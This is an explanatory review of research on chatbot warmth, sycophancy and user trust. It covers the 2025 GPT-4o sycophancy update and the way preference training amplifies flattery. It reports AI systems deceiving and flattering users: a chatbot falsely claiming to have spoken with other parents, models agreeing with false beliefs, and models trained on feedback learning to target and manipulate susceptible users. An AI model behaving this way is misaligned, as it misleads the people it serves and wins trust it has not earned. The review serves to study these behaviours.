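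One sample conversation illustrates a risk of warmth. The default chatbot opened by telling a parent, "Many parents I've spoken with have questions about this vaccine", though it had no such experience. It also offered information to help her make the best choice, when its instructions were to persuade her to make a particular one. A clinician reviewed 50 of the chatbots' most evidence-based replies and judged them all accurate, but such a check would not catch a false claim about having spoken with other parents. The results for the open aim suggest the chatbot could have stated its purpose without losing much of its effect.

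A chatbot may work better if parents can return to it. In a Chinese school trial, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot that parents could consult whenever they liked for two weeks. According to Sehgal and colleagues, those parents were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than a comparison group that received nothing. The trial does not show that a chatbot works better than a leaflet, because it did not compare the two.

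### Warmth and competence

The vaccine trial shows the effect on parents' intentions but not whether the more empathetic chatbot gained their trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues measured trust directly in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026). They instructed Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Fifty-eight people questioned all nine versions on an assigned topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each version from 1 to 7.

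Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while doing the same for warmth increased it by 0.6. The comparison seems fair because the instructions changed perceived warmth (2.8 points) about as much as perceived competence (3.0 points). Most of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels. Warmth beyond the medium level produced no detectable increase in trust, so designers have little reason to make an already civil assistant warmer.

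A parallel experiment with 57 people compared versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. When the chatbot expressed understanding of the user's state of mind, trust rose by about half a point. When it claimed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human-like and felt closer to it but did not trust it more.

Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence independently in their main experiment, which therefore resembles the design for detecting earned trust. They found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on competence. Warmth increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one, as one would expect if warmth only pleased users. It even made the chatbot seem about 0.4 points more competent.

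Nearly all the participants were young, with an average age of 21, and the researchers did not select them for scepticism. They also met the nine versions one after another, which would have made incompetence easy to notice. A user with one assistant and no rival to compare it with may be slower to see that it is friendly and wrong. (Kadambi and colleagues changed only the instructions, and training a model to be warm may have other effects.)

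### When trust and belief move together

Belief should depend heavily on trust when a speaker offers nothing except an assertion. Suppose a man is 80% sure of a conspiracy theory and an AI tells him it is false without giving a reason. He thinks the AI reports the truth with probability *t*, and that otherwise it would call the theory false regardless. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new information, his confidence in the theory should become

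**0.8(1 − *t*) / [0.8(1 − *t*) + 0.2]**

If *t* is 0.5, his confidence falls 13 points to 67%. If *t* is 0.2, it falls only 4 points to 76%, so his lower trust removes more than two-thirds of the effect.

Someone who doubts the Moon landings can check some arguments without trusting the AI. If it tells him that a rod held out the Apollo flag, he can look for the rod in photographs.

The conspiracy dialogues were somewhere in between. People could judge some of the reasoning for themselves, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a fake moon landing secret for over 50 years. They probably took other claims on trust, such as a government institute's estimate that steel had reached 1,000°C. Someone who distrusts the government has reason to doubt that figure even if the AI quotes it correctly. This mixture would explain why sceptics whose trust was two points below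 average still changed their beliefs about 70% as much as everyone else.

People can also come to trust a system more without changing their beliefs. Warmth made people trust Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot more, but gave them no better reason to accept its answers. Conspiracy believers could trust Infobot and still skim the articles they disliked.

If a doubter is unlikely to trust the assistant, it should look for evidence she can judge without trusting it. Suppose the woman with the hospital bill is certain that the hospital cheated her, and the assistant thinks both blood tests took place. That night's test results would settle the matter, whereas sympathy or a paragraph presenting both sides as equally likely would not. If the results show two tests, she has a reason to change her mind about the bill and then to trust the assistant a little more, but if they show only one, she has a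 reason to trust it less.

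## Does agreeing with users make them trust a system more?

If the woman is certain that the hospital cheated her, an assistant could please her sooner by agreeing than by sending her to find that night's test results. Experiments suggest that people tend to trust a chatbot slightly more when it takes their side, but they can lose trust when they notice that it is wrong or when its agreement looks like flattery.

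### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments about quarrels, where an adviser usually hears only one side. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done, using 11,587 prompts of three kinds. Some asked for everyday advice. Others came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had voted against the writer. The remaining prompts described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

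On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the figures for the three kinds of prompt were 48, 51 and 47. On the forum posts, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases, although the human readers had sided with none of the writers. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so current models may behave differently.

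Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

People who received approval became more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in their own. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

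Approval had a much smaller effect on trust. It raised performance trust by 6% to 8% and moral trust by 6% to 9% on the questionnaire Malle and Ullman describe, or about half a point at most on a seven-point scale. People were also 13% more willing to consult the system again.

In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The AI label lowered performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09, but it made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Some people in Lit and colleagues' study similarly followed security advice from a chatbot they distrusted.

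### A reward for agreement or a penalty for criticism?

These experiments cannot show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, explaining that people often read supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. If trust fell only because people resent being told they behaved badly, an assistant could avoid much of the loss by criticising them considerately, as in Isley and colleagues' rewritten comments, and would gain nothing by flattering them.

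Disagreeing with users does seem to make them uncomfortable. In an experiment with 432 employees, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *Partner or Rival?*, found that people felt more cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) when an AI's recommendations conflicted more with their own judgement. The researchers studied this dissonance as a possible cause of aversion to AI.

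A conversation on an unrelated subject would make a better baseline, and PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that included one. Participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them or one that had no special instructions, while a control group chatted about dogs and cats. A second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and other political issues.

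*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises findings that chatbots that agreed with users made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Users also rated the agreeing replies more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The ratings measure what users liked, which may differ from what they trusted.

### When people could see the right answer

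An earlier experiment found that people trusted an assistant less when it was set up to agree with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave an initial answer to each question and then a final one. In between, they had to consult an assistant on the first question but could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with them.

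With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the assistant and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeing version. Carro describes this as trusting the assistant 94% and 58% of the time, but these figures are the percentages of people who used and followed it on every question.

Even 58% probably overstates their trust. Following an assistant that agrees with you just means keeping your first answer, so a participant could dismiss its opinion and still count as trusting it. Among people who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeing assistant throughout, but 15 of them said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them.

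Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among people with the agreeing assistant, stated trust fell significantly in those who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not in those who didn't (p = .26). This is consistent with people losing trust only when they can see the assistant's errors. But each subgroup had only about 25 people, so trust may also have fallen among those who didn't see the answers, by too little to detect.

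A more serious weakness is that Carro rejected 70 entrants, or 41%. Some had not followed the instructions, but others had used the agreeing assistant when it malfunctioned and gave accurate answers. Removing them made the assistant look more consistently sycophantic than it was. It also meant that random assignment no longer guaranteed that the two groups were alike. Carro also acknowledges that the assistant's agreement was highly exaggerated, so people may have objected to its tone as much as to its wrong answers.

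### Agreement with and without praise

Sun and Wang varied a chatbot's tone and its agreement with users independently. They chose driverless cars as the topic because opinions in a preliminary survey were fairly evenly divided. Each of 224 people discussed them with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. All four chatbots opened with a balanced overview, asked for the participant's opinion and drew on the same set of facts.

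Two of the chatbots had hidden instructions to adapt their stance, stressing only the benefits of driverless cars if the participant supported them and only the risks if the participant was sceptical. The other two presented pros and cons throughout. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and used praise such as "You're absolutely right!", while the other was professional and showed no praise or emotion.

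Participants rated how authentic their chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

| | Presented both sides | Adapted to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Without praise | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when it didn't. Sun and Wang found that praise changed the effect of agreement (p = .033), but the evidence for each half of the pattern is weaker. Judging by the standard errors, the differences of 0.48 in the top row and 0.38 in the bottom row could each be due to chance. The combined effect was also small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity that other factors left unexplained.

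Participants' comments support this pattern. Of the people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose chatbot agreed without praise noticed the agreement but doubted that it was programmed, because "I think I was making good points". In a sample conversation, that chatbot answers a supporter of driverless cars with "Available data supports your observation", which sounds like a report on the evidence rather than a compliment.

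*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, an account of the research from Sun's university, the University of Florida, says that the chatbots' shifts of opinion were much less noticeable without the compliments. This is plausible, but Sun and Wang report how much people noticed the shifts only as a combined figure for the praising and neutral chatbots. People rated the adapting chatbots 4.58 out of 7 for adjusting to their views and the balanced ones 4.01, so many participants saw adaptation where there was none.

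#### What happened to trust

Agreement and praise also affected trust in ways unrelated to authenticity. Sun and Wang used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate reaction.

Agreement reduced reactance, which averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbots and 2.75 with the balanced ones. The researchers estimate that this reduction raised cognitive trust (how reliable and expert the chatbot seemed) by 0.25 points and people's intention to keep using the chatbot by 0.15 points. Reactance was low in both groups, so even the balanced chatbots, which kept raising the other side, did not annoy people much.

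Praise increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person, from 3.56 to 4.10. This increase in turn added about 0.16 points to cognitive trust and 0.27 to affective trust, which is based on feelings of care and attachment.

Sun and Wang's conclusion that agreement with praise lowered trust covers only the effect through authenticity. They report no comparison of average trust across the four chatbots. The flattering, agreeing chatbot may have gained trust on balance, because the gain in cognitive trust from lower reactance (0.25 points) was larger than the difference that praise made through authenticity (0.16 points). However, these figures come from separate analyses, so we can't simply add them up. They also all depend on questions that people answered in a single sitting, so someone who already trusted her chatbot may have rated it as more authentic for that reason.

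It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to praise. Participants rated the praising chatbots 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant, but it is no larger than its standard error. The gap was 0.70 in a pretest. The researchers acknowledge that the neutral chatbots were also more formal, so people may have been reacting to formality.

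Cheng and colleagues found something similar with many more people. In one experiment, they varied the style of the replies. Approval seems to have raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the style was neutral and machine-like, but a warm, human-like style cut that gain by 0.57 points, or nearly all of it. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.14 points. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt.

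Average attitudes to driverless cars did not change in Sun and Wang's experiment. This is partly because an agreeing chatbot pushes supporters one way and opponents the other, so the shifts cancel out in an average. The researchers therefore also counted people whose original opinion held steady or grew stronger. These were 73% of people who used the chatbot that agreed without praise and 57% of those who used its balanced counterpart. With about 50 people in each of these two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

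### Sharing an opinion without adapting

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, gave each of 1,000 people in Britain a chatbot that argued for or against a proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich or mandatory quotas for women in leadership. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random and the chatbot kept to it, so any agreement with the participant's view was a coincidence. The researchers also made the chatbot behave like either an extrovert or an introvert.

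People trusted the chatbot more when it shared their opinion. Each one-standard-deviation increase in how closely their opinions matched was associated with about 0.22 standard deviations more trust. People also found a like-minded chatbot more competent, warmer and more persuasive. A matching personality did not help. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because neither the introverts nor the chatbot kept the conversation going.

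Participants rated the chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but their opinions moved further towards the one that disagreed. Regression to the mean may explain part of this larger shift, because answers that become milder also move closer to the opposing side. It cannot explain why participants moved an average of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards the chatbot's position, whichever side it argued. A company that judged its assistant by trust or perceived persuasiveness would therefore favour one that agreed with users.

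Trusting a source that agrees with you is not necessarily foolish. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its answers right, or poor, with 50% right. A good chatbot would agree with her with probability

**0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74**

because it could agree when both are right or when both are wrong. A poor chatbot would agree with probability 0.5. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 34%.

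This reasoning holds only if the chatbot reached its answer independently. A chatbot that adapts to its users would agree with her whether it was good or poor, so its agreement tells her nothing. If she doesn't know that it adapts, she will still raise her estimate to 60%. Praise may undo some of the effect by making her suspect that the chatbot would have agreed with anyone. (Political opinions have no answer key, but people may still treat a shared opinion as a sign of good judgement.)

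### Agreement from an unexpected quarter

Researchers can also use political parties to separate agreement from credibility, because people expect members of their own party to agree with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant wrote a short statement on a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the statement.

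The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which belonged to the participant's party and agreed.

| Chatbot | Trust in AI afterwards | Satisfaction with the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.26 | −0.71 |

People were mostly more satisfied when a chatbot agreed with them, but they did not generally trust it more. They trusted AI less after talking to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them than after talking to one that disagreed, although they enjoyed the agreeable conversation more. A Republican chatbot that endorses a Democrat's opinion of tariffs may seem out of character, and people did consider chatbots that defied expectations less representative of their parties.

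The result on trust needs some caution, partly because Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They had also asked participants before the conversation whether AI systems give "a fair and accurate representation of what someone thinks or says". If participants still had this idea in mind afterwards, low trust may have meant only that they thought the chatbot imitated a Republican poorly.

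The conversations that lowered trust the most also had the benefit of narrowing the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The gap was 3 to 5 points smaller, on a 100-point scale, than after conversations with an agreeing member of their own party. Most such effects had disappeared a month later.

### Does it depend on what users can see?

The seemingly conflicting results of Carro, Cheng and colleagues, and Sun and Wang are consistent if agreeing with users lowers their trust when they can see that the system is wrong or is flattering them, and raises it otherwise.

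| Experiment | Visible error? | Visible flattery? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, correct answers shown | Yes | Yes | Trust fell |
| Carro, correct answers not shown | Rarely | Yes | No significant change in ratings, but critical comments |
| Sun and Wang, with praise | No | Yes | Agreement seemed less authentic |
| Sun and Wang, without praise | No | Hardly | Agreement seemed more authentic |
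| Cheng and colleagues, warm style | Rarely | Partly | Almost no gain in moral trust |
| Cheng and colleagues, neutral style | Rarely | Hardly | Trust rose |
| Eder and colleagues | No | No | Trust rose |

When a user asks an AI system about a quarrel, its errors are hard to notice because the other person is not there to object. Cheng and colleagues found that replies approving of the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair", and those who considered a model more objective were more strongly influenced by it.

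An error can also stay hidden when everything the system says is true. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with GPT-5.1 supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. One version of the chatbot chose examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12, which also obeys the true rule, so the participant has no false statement to catch.

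The example 8-10-12 would mislead even a careful reasoner who assumed that the chatbot picked its examples at random. Between 2 and 100, 48 sequences fit the narrow rule (even numbers that go up by two), while 125,000 fit the true rule (three even numbers in any order, counting repeats). A random example from the narrow rule is about 2,600 times as likely to be 8-10-12 as a random example from the true rule, so the participant should become far more confident in the wrong answer after seeing it. A single example such as 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule, would have refuted that answer.

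When the examples were random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the examples fitted their guesses and 5.9% when ordinary GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which examples to choose. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also increased participants' confidence about as much as the version that confirmed their guesses. Batista and Griffiths did not measure trust, but users who feel they are getting closer to an answer have little reason to doubt the system helping them.

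Visibility is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways. Carro compared an agreeing assistant with an accurate one, Sun and Wang with a balanced one, and Cheng and colleagues with one that told people they were wrong. An agreeing assistant will look worse beside an accurate one than beside a critical one. People may also want different things from a chatbot on different subjects. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants the correct date, not her own guess repeated, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want support.

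The results on flattery are less consistent than those on error. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth slightly raised trust, even in incompetent chatbots. Sun and Wang's results and Cheng and colleagues' both suggest that warmth may arouse suspicion only when the chatbot also agrees with the user. Even then, warmth seems mostly to have cancelled a gain in trust rather than caused a clear loss.

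If the explanation is right, the trust users place in a system that quietly agrees with them is unearned, because they would keep trusting it after any loss of accuracy they couldn't see. Warning users about gushing compliments would not help much, because the problem is harder to notice when the tone is neutral.

### What this means for sceptics

Very little of this evidence is about people who distrust AI. Only Cheng and colleagues tested whether people's attitude to AI changed the effect of agreement.

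| Study | How it used people's earlier attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Tested whether it changed the effects of approval |
| Sun and Wang | Adjusted for it, but did not compare sceptics with others |
| Kim and colleagues | Used it to balance the groups, but did not compare them by trust |
| Carro | Measured trust beforehand only to calculate the change |
| Eder and colleagues | Did not examine it |

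Cheng and colleagues found no sign that approval raised trust less among people with a low opinion of AI than among others. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, approval did more to convince people they were right if they viewed AI favourably. Sceptics may therefore have been somewhat harder to mislead, but the researchers don't report this pattern in their other two experiments.

In the experiment with labels, people who trusted their adviser less were no less influenced by it, which is a further warning to sceptics. But these people distrusted a particular reply because of a label the researchers had assigned at random. Someone with a long-standing distrust of AI might read the whole reply more critically, or never ask a chatbot about a quarrel.

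A sceptic who doubts a chatbot's competence might reasonably take agreement as a good sign, as in the earlier calculation, but one who thinks the company built it to please users should not. That belief has some basis, because training on people's ratings can favour agreement.

Suppose this second sceptic is again 80% sure of her answer. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is good, 20% that it is poor but independent, and 50% that it is a flatterer that always agrees. Bayes' rule gives her new estimates.

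| Kind of chatbot | Before it answers | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 27% | 44% |
| Poor but independent | 20% | 12% | 56% |
| Flatterer | 50% | 61% | 0% |

A sceptical user should trust a system slightly less when it agrees with her, because a flatterer was certain to agree, and more when it disagrees, because that rules out flattery. None of these experiments tested this prediction, and a real sceptic may be too annoyed by disagreement to reason this way. Sun and Wang's results on reactance suggest the annoyance would usually be mild.

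If the chatbot disagreed with the woman with the bill, she would think it more likely to be poor than good, so it should give a reason she can check. If she says the emergency fee is also too high, but her insurance policy lists exactly that fee, the chatbot should tell her so and point to the page. She would then have more reason to believe what it says about the blood test.

This works only if the disagreement is real. A company could have its assistant dispute a trivial point early in every conversation, much as the lender's partner staged an arithmetic slip. Flatterers would then sometimes disagree too, so she could infer much less from disagreement.

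## How are models tuned to win trust, and why does tuning slide into flattery?

A company may want its assistant to tell the woman she is wrong about the emergency fee and point to the page in her policy. It can write that instruction into the system prompt or train the model to behave that way. Training usually relies on example replies and then on ratings. The ratings cause much of the flattery, because a rater can easily see whether a reply is agreeable but may be unable to tell whether it is right.

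### From example replies to a trained manner

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on ideal replies written by people or other models. For the billing assistant, these replies might quote the relevant lines of a bill, admit what is uncertain and suggest a way to check the answer. The model predicts each reply one fragment at a time, and training makes the fragment the writer chose slightly more probable. Eventually the model answers the same way about bills that no writer covered.

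Examples show what a good reply looks like but not how much worse the alternatives are, so developers also collect ratings. A common method is to have the model write two replies to the same message and ask a person which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. They usually fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

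**P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))**

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 0.5 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring reply 62% of the time.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring replies more probable. If nothing held this process back, the model could drift into odd replies that happen to score well. Developers therefore often charge a penalty for moving away from the old model, and a number called β sets its size. Training then tries to maximise

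**average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)**

Making a reply slightly more probable gains its reward but costs β × (log(new/old) + 1). At the best solution this net gain is the same for every reply, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting probability from one reply to another. Rearranging gives a standard result:

**new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward / β)**

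Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a small bias in the ratings can grow.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose the woman writes that the hospital cheated her. Before tuning, the model agrees outright 25% of the time and suggests a check the other 75%. Raters cannot see the hospital's records and tend to prefer the reply that agrees, so the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:3 to 7.4:3, so the model now agrees 71% of the time.

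A smaller penalty makes the shift larger.

| β | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

In every row, raters prefer the agreeing reply only 62% of the time, but training can turn this modest majority into a near-certainty.

The same arithmetic can also help the woman. If raters had that night's test results in front of them and preferred the suggested check by 0.5, outright agreement would fall from 25% to 4% at a β of 0.25. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what raters can verify. People who use a chatbot every day usually can't verify much, and they tend to like replies that take their side.

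### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added everyday ratings of this kind to its training through a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was part of an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, that by OpenAI's own account flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of users' feedback and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

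Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen in the formula, suppose the primary signal is 0.4 higher for the suggested check, the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is 0.6 higher for the agreeing reply, and β is again 0.25. With the primary signal alone, the billing assistant agrees 6% of the time. If the company gives the two signals equal weight, it agrees 33% of the time, although the primary signal has not changed.

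OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, which persuaded the company to go ahead.

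That trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them. If the assistant wrongly tells the woman that the hospital cheated her, she may click thumbs-up that evening and learn about the mistake weeks later, after the click has gone into the data.

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model, and to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

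The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Warmth without ratings

A model can also become more sycophantic when nobody rates its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models only on example replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, without changing their meaning or accuracy, and compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm versions: GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama.

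The researchers tested each model on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after training it to be warmer. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with a rise of 8.6 points in medicine and 4.9 in general knowledge.

They also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In one example with both, a user said they felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

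| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Much of the increase was plain inaccuracy. In the analysis of mistaken beliefs, warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points were extra deference. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

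Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. In the most useful control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

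It is unclear whether friendliness by itself leads to flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth to include "validating language" as well as empathy and an informal tone, and a model that has learned to validate people may also validate their mistakes. An experiment that trained a model to be sympathetic without validating users could separate the effects of sympathy and validation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

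Asking for warmth in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning, but when users stated wrong beliefs, Qwen-32b still scored up to 14 points lower and the larger Llama up to 12. These models are old, and large companies may train warmth in more carefully, but a small company building a companion app might well use the same simple fine-tuning method.

Making a model more than civil looks like a poor trade-off for a company trying to win over sceptics, because the extra warmth brought no detectable gain in trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment.

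### Training on whole conversations

Rating one reply at a time also discourages collaborative behaviour. A question like "Can you get that night's test results?" looks less helpful than a confident verdict, and its value appears only when the woman comes back with the results. To address this, CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, has a simulated user continue the conversation after a candidate reply, then scores the reply by how the conversation turns out.

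The result depends on how much the simulated user resembles a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a human. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people typed in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Each simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, such as making a text more concise. Two other models saw the goal and scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

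The researchers then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and choose between them. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time, give or take 4 points.

Models that role-play users are unusually cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Giving the role-playing models personalities, such as an impatient one, helped somewhat on a separate test of real tasks. Larger role-playing models did not help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

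Training an assistant only with polite, trusting simulated users is a particular problem when designing for sceptics, because the assistant never has to answer someone who thinks its maker is dishonest. The obvious remedy would be to fine-tune the simulator on real messages from sceptics, but WildChat contains few from strong sceptics because its messages come from people who chose to use a chatbot.

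Suh and colleagues measured preference, not trust. On the separate test, training with the fine-tuned simulator improved clarity, detail and neutrality but had no significant effect on numerical accuracy or code correctness.

#### Learning whom to flatter

Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models using simulated users' approval as the reward. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

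This is unsurprising because the formula for preference training applies separately to each conversation. For example, two users may have the same bill, but one's message suggests she will reward agreement by 0.5, while the other's suggests she will penalise it by 0.5. With a β of 0.25, the assistant agrees with the first 71% of the time and with the second 4% of the time. If 2% of users are like the first and the rest are like the second, it agrees in only about 6% of all conversations, so its average rate of agreement looks harmless.

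A sceptic who tests such an assistant may therefore get honest answers because her messages sound sceptical. She could recommend it in good faith to her more trusting sister, whom it would flatter. A better test would be to write the same question in both women's voices and compare the answers.

### Removing praise can leave the agreement

One way to repair a flattering model is to change its internal workings. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate signals of praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. They used simple facts the model already knew. For example, if a user said that 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model would agree.

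A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that did not, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *w*, for that behaviour. They could then change the numbers *h* at a given layer while the model was writing a reply:

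**new *h* = *h* + α*w***

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were nearly identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99 out of 1, but by layer 25 their similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed distinct from both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly affected its praise or its agreement with true claims. The other two directions also mainly affected their own behaviours, and results were much the same in two smaller models.

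A developer could therefore remove the compliments but leave the false agreement. Sun and Wang's experiment suggests that this could make the problem worse, because agreement seemed more authentic without praise.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, traced how a user's opinion displaces a correct answer. When they told seven small models "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong option, the models chose that option 64% of the time on average. One Llama model began to favour the user's answer around layer 19, and it never favoured the correct answer as strongly as it did when the user gave no opinion. Claiming to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by less than 5 percentage points in any model. Attributing the opinion to other people ("They believe") reduced agreement, so a user who wants a more independent answer could try not presenting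 an opinion as her own.

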